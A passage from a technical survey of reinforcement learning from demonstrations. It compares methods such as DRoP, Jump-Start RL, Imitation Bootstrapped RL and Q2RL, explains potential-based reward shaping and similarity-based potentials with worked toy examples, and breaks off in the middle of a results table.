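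Under Q-learning's standard conditions, the Q-values converge to the optimal ones whichever source chooses the moves, so the learner's estimate converges to the value of the best policy. This guarantee doesn't strictly apply to the experiments, which used approximate values and a constant learning rate.

The last step compares the two numbers. If following the clone is worth at least as much, following it does no harm. If it is worth less, the learner follows it only through the lottery, with a probability below ε, so bad advice does no more harm than ordinary exploration.

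Once the Q-values are optimal, however, the clone can at best tie with them, so the argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that Q-learning converges anyway. It also depends on choosing the source by lottery. Wang and Taylor tried a version that always follows the source with the higher number, and a few unlucky early moves could leave the learner's number too low for the learner to be chosen again.

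The argument also doesn't establish how long convergence takes. Once it converged, Q-learning would reach the same score with any demonstrations. The Cartpole learners finished with scores from 942 to 2,411, so most must have been far from convergence.

### When demonstrators disagree

DRoP extends easily to several demonstrators by keeping a separate number for each. When Wang and Taylor gave it all five Cartpole sets at once, it finished at 2,286, close to the 2,411 it reached with the best set alone. It used the best demonstrator for 23% of its moves and the random one for 2%. CHAT finished at 983 with the same mixture.

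Li (2019), in *Reinforcement learning from internal, partially correct, and multiple demonstrations*, proposes two-level Q-learning for the same problem. The lower table holds ordinary Q-values. The upper table scores each adviser in each state, and the learner itself counts as one of the advisers. After every move, the method updates the lower table as usual and copies the results upwards:

- a demonstrator's score is the Q-value of the action that demonstrator suggests
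- the learner's score is the highest Q-value of any action

One move can therefore update the scores of all the demonstrators who suggested it. A demonstrator's score can equal the learner's but never exceed it. The advice matters mainly before the first reward, when all scores are tied at zero, and during exploration, when the learner picks a random adviser instead of a random action.

Li tested two-level Q-learning in a maze with three simulated experts. Each expert usually moved correctly in one third of the maze and randomly elsewhere. In another task, the learner had to visit flags of three colours, and each expert knew how to collect only one colour. Two-level Q-learning beat both CHAT and plain Q-learning in these tasks. It also beat both in the video game Pong, using 420 games from a human and 420 from a rule-based program. CHAT is a fairly weak baseline here because it wasn't designed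 for conflicting advice, and Li had to add a voting rule.

Demonstrators can also disagree because they want different things. Two drivers may turn different ways at a junction because they have different destinations, and neither is wrong. Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee (2020), in *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators*, handle this by comparing goals. Their method describes each demonstrator's reward function, and that of the learner's task, by a list of weights w on shared features. It then looks for the mixture of demonstrators whose combined weights come closest to the task's:

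minimise the expected value of ‖w_task − Σ aᵢ wᵢ‖², where the shares aᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1

The weights are uncertain, so the calculation also penalises relying heavily on a demonstrator whose goal is unclear. The learner trains on each person's or program's recordings in proportion to these shares, then gradually shifts to training on its own experience.

In a simulated supply chain with a factory and six warehouses, the demonstrations came from three scenarios with different cheap shipping routes. The new task resembled two of them. The method relied on those two about equally and earned substantially more than with either one alone. It also outperformed HAT with a modern form of policy reuse, except in one scenario where they tied. But the method needs a reward label for every recorded step, which most recordings of people don't have.

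### Handing over on a schedule

DRoP and two-level Q-learning both compare sources by estimated reward, but these estimates are poor early in training. Some later methods avoid the problem by handing control to the learner on a schedule.

*Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) divides each episode between two policies. A fixed guide policy, such as a clone, acts for the first h steps, and the learner acts for the rest. At first h covers the whole episode. Whenever their combined performance passes a set threshold, h shrinks and the learner takes over earlier.

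In the row of five squares, the guide would first take the learner to square 4, where the learner only has to discover one move to the right. Next, the learner would start from square 3 and have to find its way to square 4, where it already knows to move right. This way, it never has to find the whole route by chance.

Uchendu and colleagues prove that this can make a huge difference. For some tasks, simple random exploration needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the length of the task. With a suitable guide and a table of values, the shortfall from optimal performance after T samples is at most proportional to

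C × H^(5/2) × S^(1/2) × A / T^(1/2)

where H is the length of an episode, S the number of states and A the number of actions. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the best policy visits a state at a given step and how often the guide does. The guide can choose poor actions as long as it visits the right states. If it never visits a state that the best policy needs, C is infinite and the guarantee is lost.

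Their experiments fit this account. In them, a simulated robot arm had to use camera images to grasp a particular object. The table shows success rates after training.

| Demonstrations | Clone alone | Q-learning with demonstrations in memory | Jump-Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 29% | 54% |
| 200 | 16% | 44% | 52% |
| 2,000 | 30% | 15% | 52% |
| 20,000 | 48% | 27% | 55% |

A clone that succeeded only 5% of the time could still guide a learner to a 54% success rate. Choosing h, the number of steps the guide takes, at random in each episode was slower at first but eventually worked about as well as following a schedule, so the useful starting states seem to matter more than their order. With 20,000 demonstrations, a rival method that also learned from them reached 55% too, so the advantage disappeared. Uchendu and colleagues also warn that a guide trained to stand still would hold the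 learner back until the schedule ended.

Dynamic action interpolation blends the two actions instead of dividing the episode. Cao (2025), in *Dynamic Action Interpolation*, computes the executed action as

(1 − w) × expert's action + w × learner's action

and raises w steadily from 0 to 1. This takes only a few lines of code. It suits actions such as motor forces, where a compromise usually makes sense, but it could fail if the expert steers left around an obstacle and the learner steers right.

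Cao tested the method on four simulated walking and running tasks. On the hardest, which used a humanoid body, it raised the average score after 250,000 steps from 349 to 1,861, and after a million steps from 2,089 to 4,646. On a two-legged walker, the final score of 4,080 barely exceeded the expert's 4,032. The expert was a clone of another program that had already trained for 500,000 steps, so the results don't show how well the method works with human demonstrations.

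Cao also claims that the method preserves long-run performance. The proof assumes that the learner's policy converges, and correctly shows that the executed actions then match it once w reaches 1. But it doesn't show that this policy is as good as the one the learner would have found alone.

### Letting the critic choose

Robots usually have continuous actions, such as how far to move a gripper, so the learner can't list every action and compare Q-values. Instead, it trains one neural network, the critic, to estimate Q-values and another, the actor, to output actions with high estimated Q-values.

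Imitation Bootstrapped RL adds a clone as a second source of actions. At every step, the clone and the actor each propose one, and the robot executes whichever has the higher Q-value according to the critic. Hu, Mirchandani and Sadigh (2023), in *Imitation Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning*, make the same choice when they compute the critic's training target:

r + γ max( Q(s′, clone's action), Q(s′, actor's action) )

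The critic can therefore assign a high value to a state where the clone acts well, even if the actor doesn't yet. Removing the clone from this target hurt performance more than removing it from the choice of actions. *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 extension to teams taught by one person, points out that the clone never enters the actor's training objective. The actor can abandon the human's behaviour as soon as the critic rates another action higher.

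Hu and colleagues acknowledge that always choosing the action with the higher Q-value can trap the learner. Suppose that in a table of values the clone's action has an estimate of 0.2 and the best action still has its starting value of 0. The learner never tries the best action, so that action's estimate never rises. A soft version avoids this by choosing randomly between the two proposals, with the higher-valued one more likely. It worked better when the learner received exact positions, but made little difference with camera images.

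Hu and colleagues tested the method on three real robot tasks. The hardest was hanging a cloth on a hook, with 30 human demonstrations and 30,000 steps of practice. The clone alone succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and the full method in 17. A difference of four trials could be due to chance, but two other ways of combining reinforcement learning with the same demonstrations succeeded in only 3 and 7. In an easier task, lifting a block that began partly out of view, the clone never succeeded, while the full method succeeded 95% of the time.

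### The untrained critic

All the methods that compare estimated rewards have their least reliable estimates at the start of training, when the human's advice is most useful. Uchendu and colleagues demonstrated the danger by training an actor to a moderate level and then continuing with a new, untrained critic. Performance fell because the actor learned to maximize the critic's meaningless scores and lost the skill it had already acquired.

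Imitation Bootstrapped RL reduces the problem by adding the demonstrations to the critic's training data, so the critic learns from successful human actions from the start. Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) tested the method with and without this added data in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*. When a real robot had to insert a peg, Imitation Bootstrapped RL matched their own method with the demonstrations and never succeeded without them. It also failed completely at assembling pipes and packing parts, even with the demonstrations.

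Their alternative, Q2RL, estimates the value of the clone's actions before the learner starts. It runs the clone for a number of episodes, records the rewards and fits an estimate V(s) of what following the clone is worth. It then works out a value for each action from how likely the clone is to take it:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α [ log π(a | s) + H(s) ]

Here α is a scaling constant, and H(s) is the clone's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are in that state. Actions the clone is likely to choose score above V(s), and unlikely ones score below it. So the rewards set the general level of the scores, while the ranking of actions depends on the assumption that people choose better actions more often.

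This assumption fails for the clumsy demonstrator from the row of squares. At square 3, the clone moves left and right equally often, so both actions get its average value there, 0.756. But moving right and then following the clone is worth 0.9, while moving left and then following it is worth only 0.613. The learner has to discover this difference from its own experience.

During training, Q2RL compares this fixed estimate for the clone's action with the estimate from the learner's critic for the actor's action, and executes the action with the higher value. The fixed estimate can't drift while the critic is still learning, but it also can't be corrected if it starts too high.

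With 50 to 100 human demonstrations per task and at most two and a half hours of practice, Q2RL multiplied the clone's success rate by 1.4 on the peg, 3.75 on the pipes and 2 on packing. It caused no safety faults, while Imitation Bootstrapped RL twice pushed the peg so hard that the robot shut down. Q2RL also trains the actor partly to imitate the clone, which may explain some of its smoother behaviour.

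The simulated results are less one-sided. When the task was to fit a square nut onto a peg and both methods had the demonstrations in memory, Q2RL succeeded 60% of the time after 100,000 steps, while Imitation Bootstrapped RL never did. After 500,000 steps, Imitation Bootstrapped RL was ahead by 94% to 81%. When the task was to move a can, however, it reached only 54% after 500,000 steps, still below the clone's 60%. Dodeja and colleagues note that it did better on a camera-based version of the can task in its original paper, perhaps because of a specialised image network, so their comparison may understate what it can do.

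## Bonuses that do not change which behaviour is best

Demonstrations can also change the learner's reward. Suppose every successful run along the row of five squares passes through square 3, so someone gives the learner a bonus of 0.3 each time it enters that square. Entering square 5 still earns 1 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is still 0.9.

From square 2, going straight to the goal earns 0.3 for entering square 3 and then the task reward two moves later, which is worth 0.81. The total is 1.11. Shuttling between squares 2 and 3 for ever earns 0.3 on every other move:

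0.3 + 0.81 × 0.3 + 0.81² × 0.3 + … = 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) = 1.58

The best policy under the new reward therefore never finishes the task. Even at square 4, turning back is worth 1.58, while stepping onto the goal is worth 1. Any bonus above 0.19 has this effect, and more training won't help, because looping earns more than finishing.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the bicycle went round in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres near its starting point.

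### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and proposed a form that avoids them. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. A move from s to s′ then earns the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem states that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it, a property called policy invariance. The theorem holds for any potential, even a badly chosen one, subject to some conditions on how episodes end.

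The proof adds up the extra reward along a run through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The same happens for every later state except the last, so after T moves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, the first term approaches zero as T grows, leaving −Φ(s₀).

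The learner can't influence this number, because it depends only on where the run began. Every policy therefore loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. Klassen adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, since the gaps between policies don't change.

In a reworked version of the loop, square 3 has a potential of 0.3 and every other square has a potential of 0. Entering square 3 now earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and leaving it brings a penalty of 0.3. The penalty comes one move later, so it is discounted to 0.27, and a round trip from square 2 earns no net bonus.

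| Extra reward | Shuttling for ever from square 2 | Going to the goal from square 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.3 on each entry to square 3 | 1.58 | 1.11 |
| Potential of 0.3 at square 3 | 0 | 0.81 |

The learner still gets an immediate bonus for reaching square 3, which may help it early in training, but it can't increase its total reward by collecting the bonus repeatedly.

The most helpful potential is the optimal value of each state. In the row, the potentials are then 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for squares 1 to 4, and 0 for the goal. Moving right earns 0 in total from every square, while moving left from square 3 earns 0.9 × 0.81 − 0.9 = −0.171, so a learner could tell good moves from bad ones by looking only at the next reward. Nobody knows these values in advance, but a rough estimate may be available. Klassen describes one from the original experiments, for a grid where 80%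 of moves went as intended and each move earned a reward of −1. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8.

### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary. Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that no other kind of bonus on transitions preserves the best behaviour in every possible task, although a different bonus can still preserve it in a particular one.

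A bonus of 0.1 for entering square 3, for example, does not change the best behaviour in the row of five. Looping from square 2 is worth 0.1 / 0.19 = 0.53, well below the 0.91 for going to the goal. But if the row had twelve squares with the goal at the far end, going to the goal would be worth only 0.49, and the same bonus would make the learner loop. The designer would have to know roughly how much the best policy earns to know that 0.1 was safe, which isn't necessary with a potential.

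This is roughly because any other bonus adds up to different totals along some pair of routes between the same two states. A task could then make the route with the smaller total slightly better, and the bonus would reverse the choice.

### Potentials for actions

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended potentials to pairs of states and actions in 2003, so a potential can also reflect what a demonstrator did in each state. The extra reward becomes

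F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the learner's next action. The sum cancels as before, but what remains is −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. If Q(s, a) is the value of an action under the task reward, its value under the shaped reward is

Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

If the potential Φ depends only on the state, subtracting it doesn't change which action is best, because every action in that state loses the same amount. If Φ also depends on the action, the advised action loses more than the others, so the learner has to add Φ back to each action's shaped value before choosing the action with the highest total.

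Forgetting this step can turn good advice into bad. Suppose a demonstrator correctly moved right at square 3, and the designer gives that action a potential of 0.3 and all other actions a potential of 0. If the learner acts optimally after its first move, the values at square 3 are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the task reward | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| Shaped value | 0.729 | 0.6 |
| Shaped value plus potential | 0.729 | 0.9 |

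A learner that compares the shaped values moves left because the demonstrator moved right. In a starker example from Brys and Taylor, one action has a potential of 1 and everything else has a potential of 0. Taking that action earns an immediate bonus of 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages the behaviour it was meant to encourage. They warn that it is difficult to set such potentials by hand and get the desired effect.

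### A head start in the Q-values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding a potential Φ has the same effect on Q-learning as changing the initial Q-values. He compared two Q-learners, one of which receives the shaping reward as well as the task reward. The other receives only the task reward, but its Q-values start higher by Φ(s) in each state s. If both go through the same sequence of states, actions and task rewards, every update changes their Q-values by the same amount.

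In the row with a potential of 0.3 at square 3, suppose the shaped learner starts with all its Q-values at 0. When it moves from square 2 to square 3, it receives 0.27, so the gap between its new estimate and its old one is 0.27. The other learner receives nothing, but its starting value for square 3 is 0.3, so its gap is also 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. When both move on to square 4, the shaped learner receives −0.3 and the other learner's new estimate is 0.3 below its starting value, so both gaps are −0.3.

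Even if the two learners are not given identical experience, their experience will be the same on average under most ways of choosing actions. Their Q-values always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Most ways of choosing actions, including taking the one with the highest Q-value with occasional random moves, depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, so both learners choose each action with the same probability.

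A similar result holds for action potentials if the learner adds them back. Write P(s, a) for the shaped Q-value plus Φ(s, a). Substituting this into the Sarsa update leaves

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α [ r + γP(s′, a′) − P(s, a) ]

This is the ordinary update without shaping, applied to value estimates that started higher by Φ(s, a). The advice serves as an initial guess, which experience gradually replaces.

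Wiewiora concludes that anyone using a table of values should set the starting values and leave the reward unchanged. Starting values are harder to set in a neural network because they depend on random weights, and training on one state can change the values of others. Shaping is more useful there, although it is no longer exactly equivalent to setting the starting values.

### When a bonus never fades

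HAT's value bonus adds a constant B to the Q-value of the action the rules select. This resembles a potential function over state-action pairs. Whether the learner can eventually override the bonus depends on how the software updates the Q-values.

Suppose the software adds B only when comparing actions and leaves it out of the Q-value updates. At square 3, the true values are 0.9 for right and 0.729 for left, a difference of 0.171. If a rule wrongly selects left and B is 0.2, left scores 0.929, which is higher than right. With any bonus above 0.171, left still scores higher after the Q-values have become exactly right, so further learning can't correct the choice.

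The software could instead use the boosted number as the current estimate in each update. The bonus is then only an error in the starting estimate, which experience removes, as in the example of holding and passing the ball. This is the same calculation as using B as an action potential and adding the potential back.

The published descriptions of HAT suggest that it uses this harmless version. Taylor and Stone, who introduced the value bonus in 2007, state that learning can negate it over time, and the 2011 paper on HAT likens it to higher starting values. Neither remark would be true of a bonus added only when the agent compares actions.

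Even so, the soccer learners may not have been able to remove the bonus completely. Their Q-values came from an approximation that spreads each update over similar situations, but a rule can switch actions at a sharp boundary, such as a distance of 5.99 metres. Near that boundary, the approximation can't easily subtract the bonus on one side without affecting the other. Removing a large bonus also takes time, which may be why Taylor and Stone's learners did so poorly with a bonus of 50.

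### How episodes end

The cancelling sum leaves a final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), which disappears only if the run continues for ever. In a task with episodes, this term can affect the learner's choices. Marek Grześ showed in 2017 that setting the potential to zero in every terminal state prevents this.

Suppose square 4 has a potential of 2, the other squares have a potential of 0, and the software stops each episode after five moves. Going straight to the goal from square 1 is worth 0.729, as before. But the learner can also reach square 4 on its third move, step back to square 3, and return to square 4 on its fifth and last move. It then keeps the last bonus for entering square 4, worth 0.9⁵ × 2 = 1.18. Because this is more than 0.729, it learns to stay near the goal until the episode ends instead of entering it.

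If the software instead treats the potential as 0 when the episode stops, the last move earns nothing extra and the detour is worth 0. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this rule applies to time limits as well as to real endings. The time-limit case is easy to overlook because the limit is often set for convenience in the experiment and is not part of the task.

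### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to improve the potential as more demonstrations come in, or as the learner itself finds out more. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2012 that policy invariance survives such changes if the reward uses each version of the potential at the right time:

F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s)

Here Φₖ is the version in use when the learner leaves s, and Φₖ₊₁ is the version in use when it arrives in s′. The potential subtracted when the learner leaves a state is then the same one used to reward its arrival. If the designer raised the potential of square 3 from 0.3 to 0.6 but the software went on using 0.3 for departures, every round trip from square 2 would earn 0.54 − 0.27 = 0.27, which is above the threshold of 0.19, so the loop would return.

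This mistake can occur when a learner stores old moves and trains on them repeatedly. Bahrpeyma warns that updating the arrival term of a stored reward while keeping the old departure term breaks the cancellation. Recomputing both terms with the latest potential avoids this problem. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) take this approach with a potential trained on a vision language model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal. They argue that wrong judgements can slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

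Shaping with a potential leaves the best behaviour unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that learning will go smoothly. Whenever the potential of a state rises by 0.3, the correct shaped values in that state all fall by 0.3, and the neural network has to learn them again. Bahrpeyma also notes that the theorem doesn't automatically apply to the original task when the potential depends on the learner's own estimates or memory. The shaped reward for the same move then depends on what the learner has already learned, so the task's states no longer fully describe the problem.

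### Turning any advice into a potential

A person may find it easier to give rewards for particular actions than to assign potentials. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to turn any such rewards into a potential. As Brys and Taylor describe it, the learner keeps a second table of Q-values for these rewards and uses it as the potential.

If A(s, a) is the advice reward, the second table learns the value of receiving −A at every step. Once its values have settled, they satisfy on average

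Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging this gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = A(s, a). The shaping reward therefore has the form of a potential difference and equals the original advice, which seems to allow any bonus while still guaranteeing that the best behaviour does not change.

Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the method can change the best policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues had started the potential at 0 and let the learner choose actions from the shaped values alone. But the amount to add back to those values is the current potential, not the one at the start of training. In the row of squares, if the advice is a reward of 0.3 for each entry to square 3, the learner receives exactly that reward once the potential settles, and it loops again.

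Adding the current potential back corrects the choice. For a learner that loops from square 2, moving right has a shaped value of 1.58 and a potential of −1.58, which sum to 0, the amount looping earns in the task. For a learner that goes to the goal, the shaped value is 1.11 and the potential is −0.3, which sum to the correct 0.81. But the correction also removes most of the help. The shaped-value and potential tables learn the same advice with opposite signs, so the advice largely cancels out before it can guide the learner.

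Behboudian and colleagues suggested keeping the advice out of the reward. Their learner still estimates the advice's value separately, but uses it only to bias the choice of actions, with a weight that shrinks to zero. This is close to policy reuse, where the human influence also ends on a schedule.

### Why a safe potential may not help

A bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged can still affect how long the learner takes to find it. Wiewiora pointed out that the choice of potential can change this time greatly, because the choice of starting Q-values can. In a task with a goal to reach, Q-values that start too low can make the time needed to find the goal grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If actions have predictable results, Q-values that start too high keep the growth polynomial, which is far slower than exponential growth.

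Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that initial Q-values strongly affect how well potential-based shaping works. They trained Q-learners on a 25 by 25 grid and used the optimal values as the potential, so the guidance was perfect. Learners whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, although their performance took a while to settle. Those that started at −1 or 1 had not found the best policy after 100,000 steps.

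The row of squares can explain why learning fails when the estimates start at −1. With the optimal values as the potential, moving left into the wall at square 1 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.729 = −0.073 each time. Doing this for ever is worth −0.729, which is worse than moving right, worth 0, but better than the starting estimate of −1. Once the learner has bumped into the wall, it therefore prefers doing so again to trying the other direction, and escapes only through repeated random moves. If the estimates start at 1, both actions are worth less than estimated, and the learner has to try each many times before the estimates settle.

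What matters is whether the first update raises or lowers the estimate. If all Q-values start at the same number Q₀, a move looks better after the first try when its total reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. Müller and Kudenko therefore recommend shifting the potential of every non-terminal state by the same amount:

shift = r / (1 − γ) − Q₀

where r is the task reward for an ordinary step. The shift preserves the designer's ranking of the states. By Wiewiora's equivalence, the learner then behaves as if it had started from the value of receiving r for ever, plus the original potential. In other words, it begins by assuming that it will never reach the goal, and the potential tells it which states are more promising.

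They tested the shift on a smaller problem, with a reward of 1 at the goal and a potential based on distance. For each starting value they tried (−1, 0 and 1), only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps. They also used a neural network on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to leave a valley. The shift that offset the penalty of 1 per step again gave the best results. The potential there was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down whenever it changes direction.

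The shift can hurt learning when episodes have a time limit. In a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and γ = 0.95, it lowers every potential by 20. The potential must be 0 at the end of an episode, so the learner gets those 20 points back on its last move, whether it has reached the goal or run out of time. Some of Müller and Kudenko's learners headed repeatedly for a square where an earlier episode had timed out. Runs in this setting either succeeded very quickly or didn't succeed during the experiment.

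The scale of the potential also affects how quickly the agent learns. When the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the Q-values start at 0, the potentials should lie between 0 and 1. If square 4 has a potential of 2, entering the goal from there gives 1 − 2 = −1, so the learner's first success lowers its value for the move that reached the goal. It would eventually learn to prefer that move, but the shaping would have delayed it. Müller and Kudenko capped their learned potential at 0.9 in 2026 for this reason.

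Even a well-scaled potential can penalise progress if it rises too gradually. With γ = 0.9, moving from a potential of 0.50 to one of 0.54 earns a shaping reward of 0.9 × 0.54 − 0.50 = −0.014. Lowering every potential by 1 makes this reward positive, but then a small step back, from −0.50 to −0.52, also earns a positive reward, 0.032. Müller and Kudenko reduce the problem by making the potential grow exponentially, which lets smaller improvements earn a positive reward.

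### The case for a weaker guarantee

Schubert, Oguz and Toussaint (2021), in *Plan-Based Relaxed Reward Shaping for Goal-Directed Tasks*, argue that the cancellation that makes potentials safe also makes them less informative. In their example, a learner starts in the middle of a short row and must pick up a flag at the right-hand end. It has spent one episode going right and another going left, but has never tried to pick up the flag.

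A potential of 0.5 at the flag's position rewards the learner for arriving, but the learner is then penalised for staying there without picking up the flag, and the discounted penalties cancel the reward exactly. Moving right and moving left therefore still look equally good from the middle of the row. If the learner instead receives a plain reward of 0.5 for every step it spends beside the flag, the value of being there carries back to the start, and moving right looks better.

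The plain reward can change the best policy, so Schubert and colleagues settle for a weaker guarantee. Under the shaped reward, the best policy must still end up in the states where the best policy for the original task ends up, though it may take a different route. They prove this for tasks that pay 1 for every step in a goal region, provided that no step elsewhere pays more than some amount Δ below 1. The discount factor must also be high enough. If the best policy is certain to be in the goal region from step t₀ onwards, any value above

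Δ^(1 / (t₀ − 1))

is enough. With Δ = 0.5 and t₀ = 10, that means a discount factor above 0.926. The requirement is much weaker if the shaping reward rises with every step towards the goal.

One experiment tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to push a box across a table to a target. The robot was guided by a rough plan, which it couldn't follow exactly because one movement in ten was random. Some of the learners that received a plain reward for progress along the plan succeeded consistently after about 300 episodes. None of the learners that used the plan as a potential did, nor did any without shaping. Müller and Kudenko's results suggest that a different offset or scale might have narrowed this gap.

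The weaker guarantee also depends on the task continuing to give reward after the learner reaches the goal. If square 5 gave a reward of 1 on every step from then on, going there from square 2 would be worth 0.3 + 0.81 / 0.1 = 8.4 with the original bonus for entering square 3, more than the 1.58 from shuttling. But in the row as it stands, reaching square 5 gives a single reward and ends the episode, so the learner can still collect more reward by delaying it.

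## Building a bonus from similarity to demonstrations

A potential speeds up learning only if its values are informative. A designer who knows the task well may be able to write a good one by hand. Brys and colleagues instead calculate the potential from recorded demonstrations. In their method, an action has a high potential in a state if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state.

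### Measuring similarity

Brys and colleagues first rescale every state variable to run from 0 to 1. To find the potential of an action, the software searches the recording for the closest state in which the demonstrator took that action. If that state is at distance d, the potential is

Φ(s, a) = exp( −d² / 2σ )

This is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a height of 1 at the demonstrated state. The constant σ determines how quickly the curve falls with distance from that state. Brys and colleagues write the curve's covariance matrix as σI, so the curve is equally wide in every direction and σ is the variance, not the standard deviation. An action the demonstrator never took has a potential of 0 in every state.

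| Distance to the closest example | σ = 0.02 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.368 | 0.905 | 0.961 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.535 | 0.779 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.082 | 0.368 |

Suppose a learner is balancing a pole on a cart, with σ = 0.2. The closest recorded state in which the demonstrator pushed left is at distance 0.2 from the learner's current state, and the closest in which they pushed right is at distance 0.5. Pushing left then has a potential of 0.905 and pushing right 0.535, a difference of 0.37 in favour of left.

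The learner can use these potentials as its initial Q-values, receive their discounted change as a shaping reward, or do both. Initializing the Q-values makes the learner prefer the demonstrated actions from its first move, but ordinary updates can soon erase that preference. Shaping maintains the bias for longer but has no effect until the learner has made a move. With shaping, the learner should also add the potential back when it compares actions, a step Brys and colleagues don't mention.

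The shaping reward is small for a learner that is already following the demonstrator. With γ = 1, going from one demonstrated state and action to the next gives a shaping reward of 1 − 1 = 0. The learner gets a positive reward when it joins the demonstrated path and an equal negative reward when it leaves.

### From one step to 4,096

Brys and colleagues tested the method on pole balancing with demonstrations of 1 to 4,096 steps. The demonstrator was a program that had learned to balance the pole almost perfectly but made 5% of its moves at random. They recorded ten demonstrations of each length and ran ten trials with each. The learner used the potential both as initial Q-values and as a shaping reward. They compared the method mainly with HAT, which summarises the same recordings with a decision tree and gives the tree's chosen actions an initial Q-value of 1.

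With 128 demonstrated steps, the similarity method learned much faster than plain Q-learning. It also outperformed HAT, because 128 steps were too few to train a useful decision tree. Across the demonstration lengths tested, the similarity method reached near-optimal play with demonstrations orders of magnitude shorter than the decision tree needed on its own. Brys and colleagues note that two well-chosen samples are enough to demonstrate an optimal policy in this task, presumably one push in each direction.

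With the longest demonstrations, however, both HAT and the decision tree alone beat the similarity method. A recording of 4,096 steps contains about 200 random moves, and one of 128 steps contains about 6. Suppose that in nearly the same state the demonstrator pushed left 19 times and right once, by accident. The potential depends only on the closest example of each action, so both pushes score almost 1 and the learner gets hardly any guidance. A decision tree would probably label the whole region "left" despite the accident, but it needs many examples to find such regions, whereas the similarity method can use a single one.

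Claude Sammut and colleagues had seen this smoothing effect earlier with human pilots, whose recorded flights contained many inconsistent and corrective movements. A decision tree trained on those recordings flew more smoothly than the pilots had.

### Four players of Mario

The second test used Super Mario Bros. and four kinds of demonstrator. The learner's input included only whether Mario could jump or shoot, whether he was on the ground, which way he was facing, and where the closest enemy was. Each demonstration was a single run.

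| Demonstrator | Average points |
|---|---|
| Partly trained program | 962 |
| Hand-written program that always heads right, sometimes jumping or running | 1,250 |
| Human | 1,924 |
| Nearly optimal program | 2,619 |

Over 1,000 episodes, the similarity method matched or beat HAT and plain Q-learning with every demonstrator, in both average and final performance. The decision tree alone did best when it copied the hand-written program and worst when it copied the human, even though the human scored over 50% more points. Brys and colleagues attribute this to people being less consistent, since they react slowly and pause to assess the situation. This makes their choices hard to summarise, but the similarity method can use each choice directly.

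The Mario learner used the potential only to set its initial Q-values, because adding the shaping reward made it less effective. So this experiment supports the similarity measure, but not its use as a bonus. Brys and colleagues suggest that the game may have behaved abnormally because the learner saw so little of the state.

They chose the parameters by hand after preliminary experiments, with σ = 0.2 for the pole and 0.5 for Mario. Users of the method must also choose the size of the potential and whether to use it for shaping, initialisation or both. They conclude that the method is "not yet an off-the-shelf solution" and suggest running several differently tuned versions in parallel.

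### Inferring a reward from the demonstrations

Suay and colleagues replaced the nearest example with a summary of all the demonstrations. They used relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward that is a weighted sum of features of the state:

R(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

The method doesn't need the demonstrator's actions, but it assumes that someone has chosen suitable features and that a weighted sum of them can describe the task. It also requires recordings of equal length, so Suay and colleagues padded the shorter maze runs and cut the longer Mario runs to 953 steps.

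The static version uses R(s) as the potential, while the dynamic version treats R(s) as advice and uses Harutyunyan and colleagues' method to turn it into a changing potential through a second table of Q-values. Suay and colleagues compared both versions with the similarity method in the same maze and Mario experiments as HAT. The totals below cover 150 episodes in the maze and 20,000 in Mario.

| Method | Maze: first episode | Maze: total | Mario: first episode | Mario: final | Mario: total |
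|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | −3,730 | −152,000 | −425 | 1,410 | 20.1 million |
| Similarity | −324 | −160,000 | 130 | 1,268 | 22.3 million |
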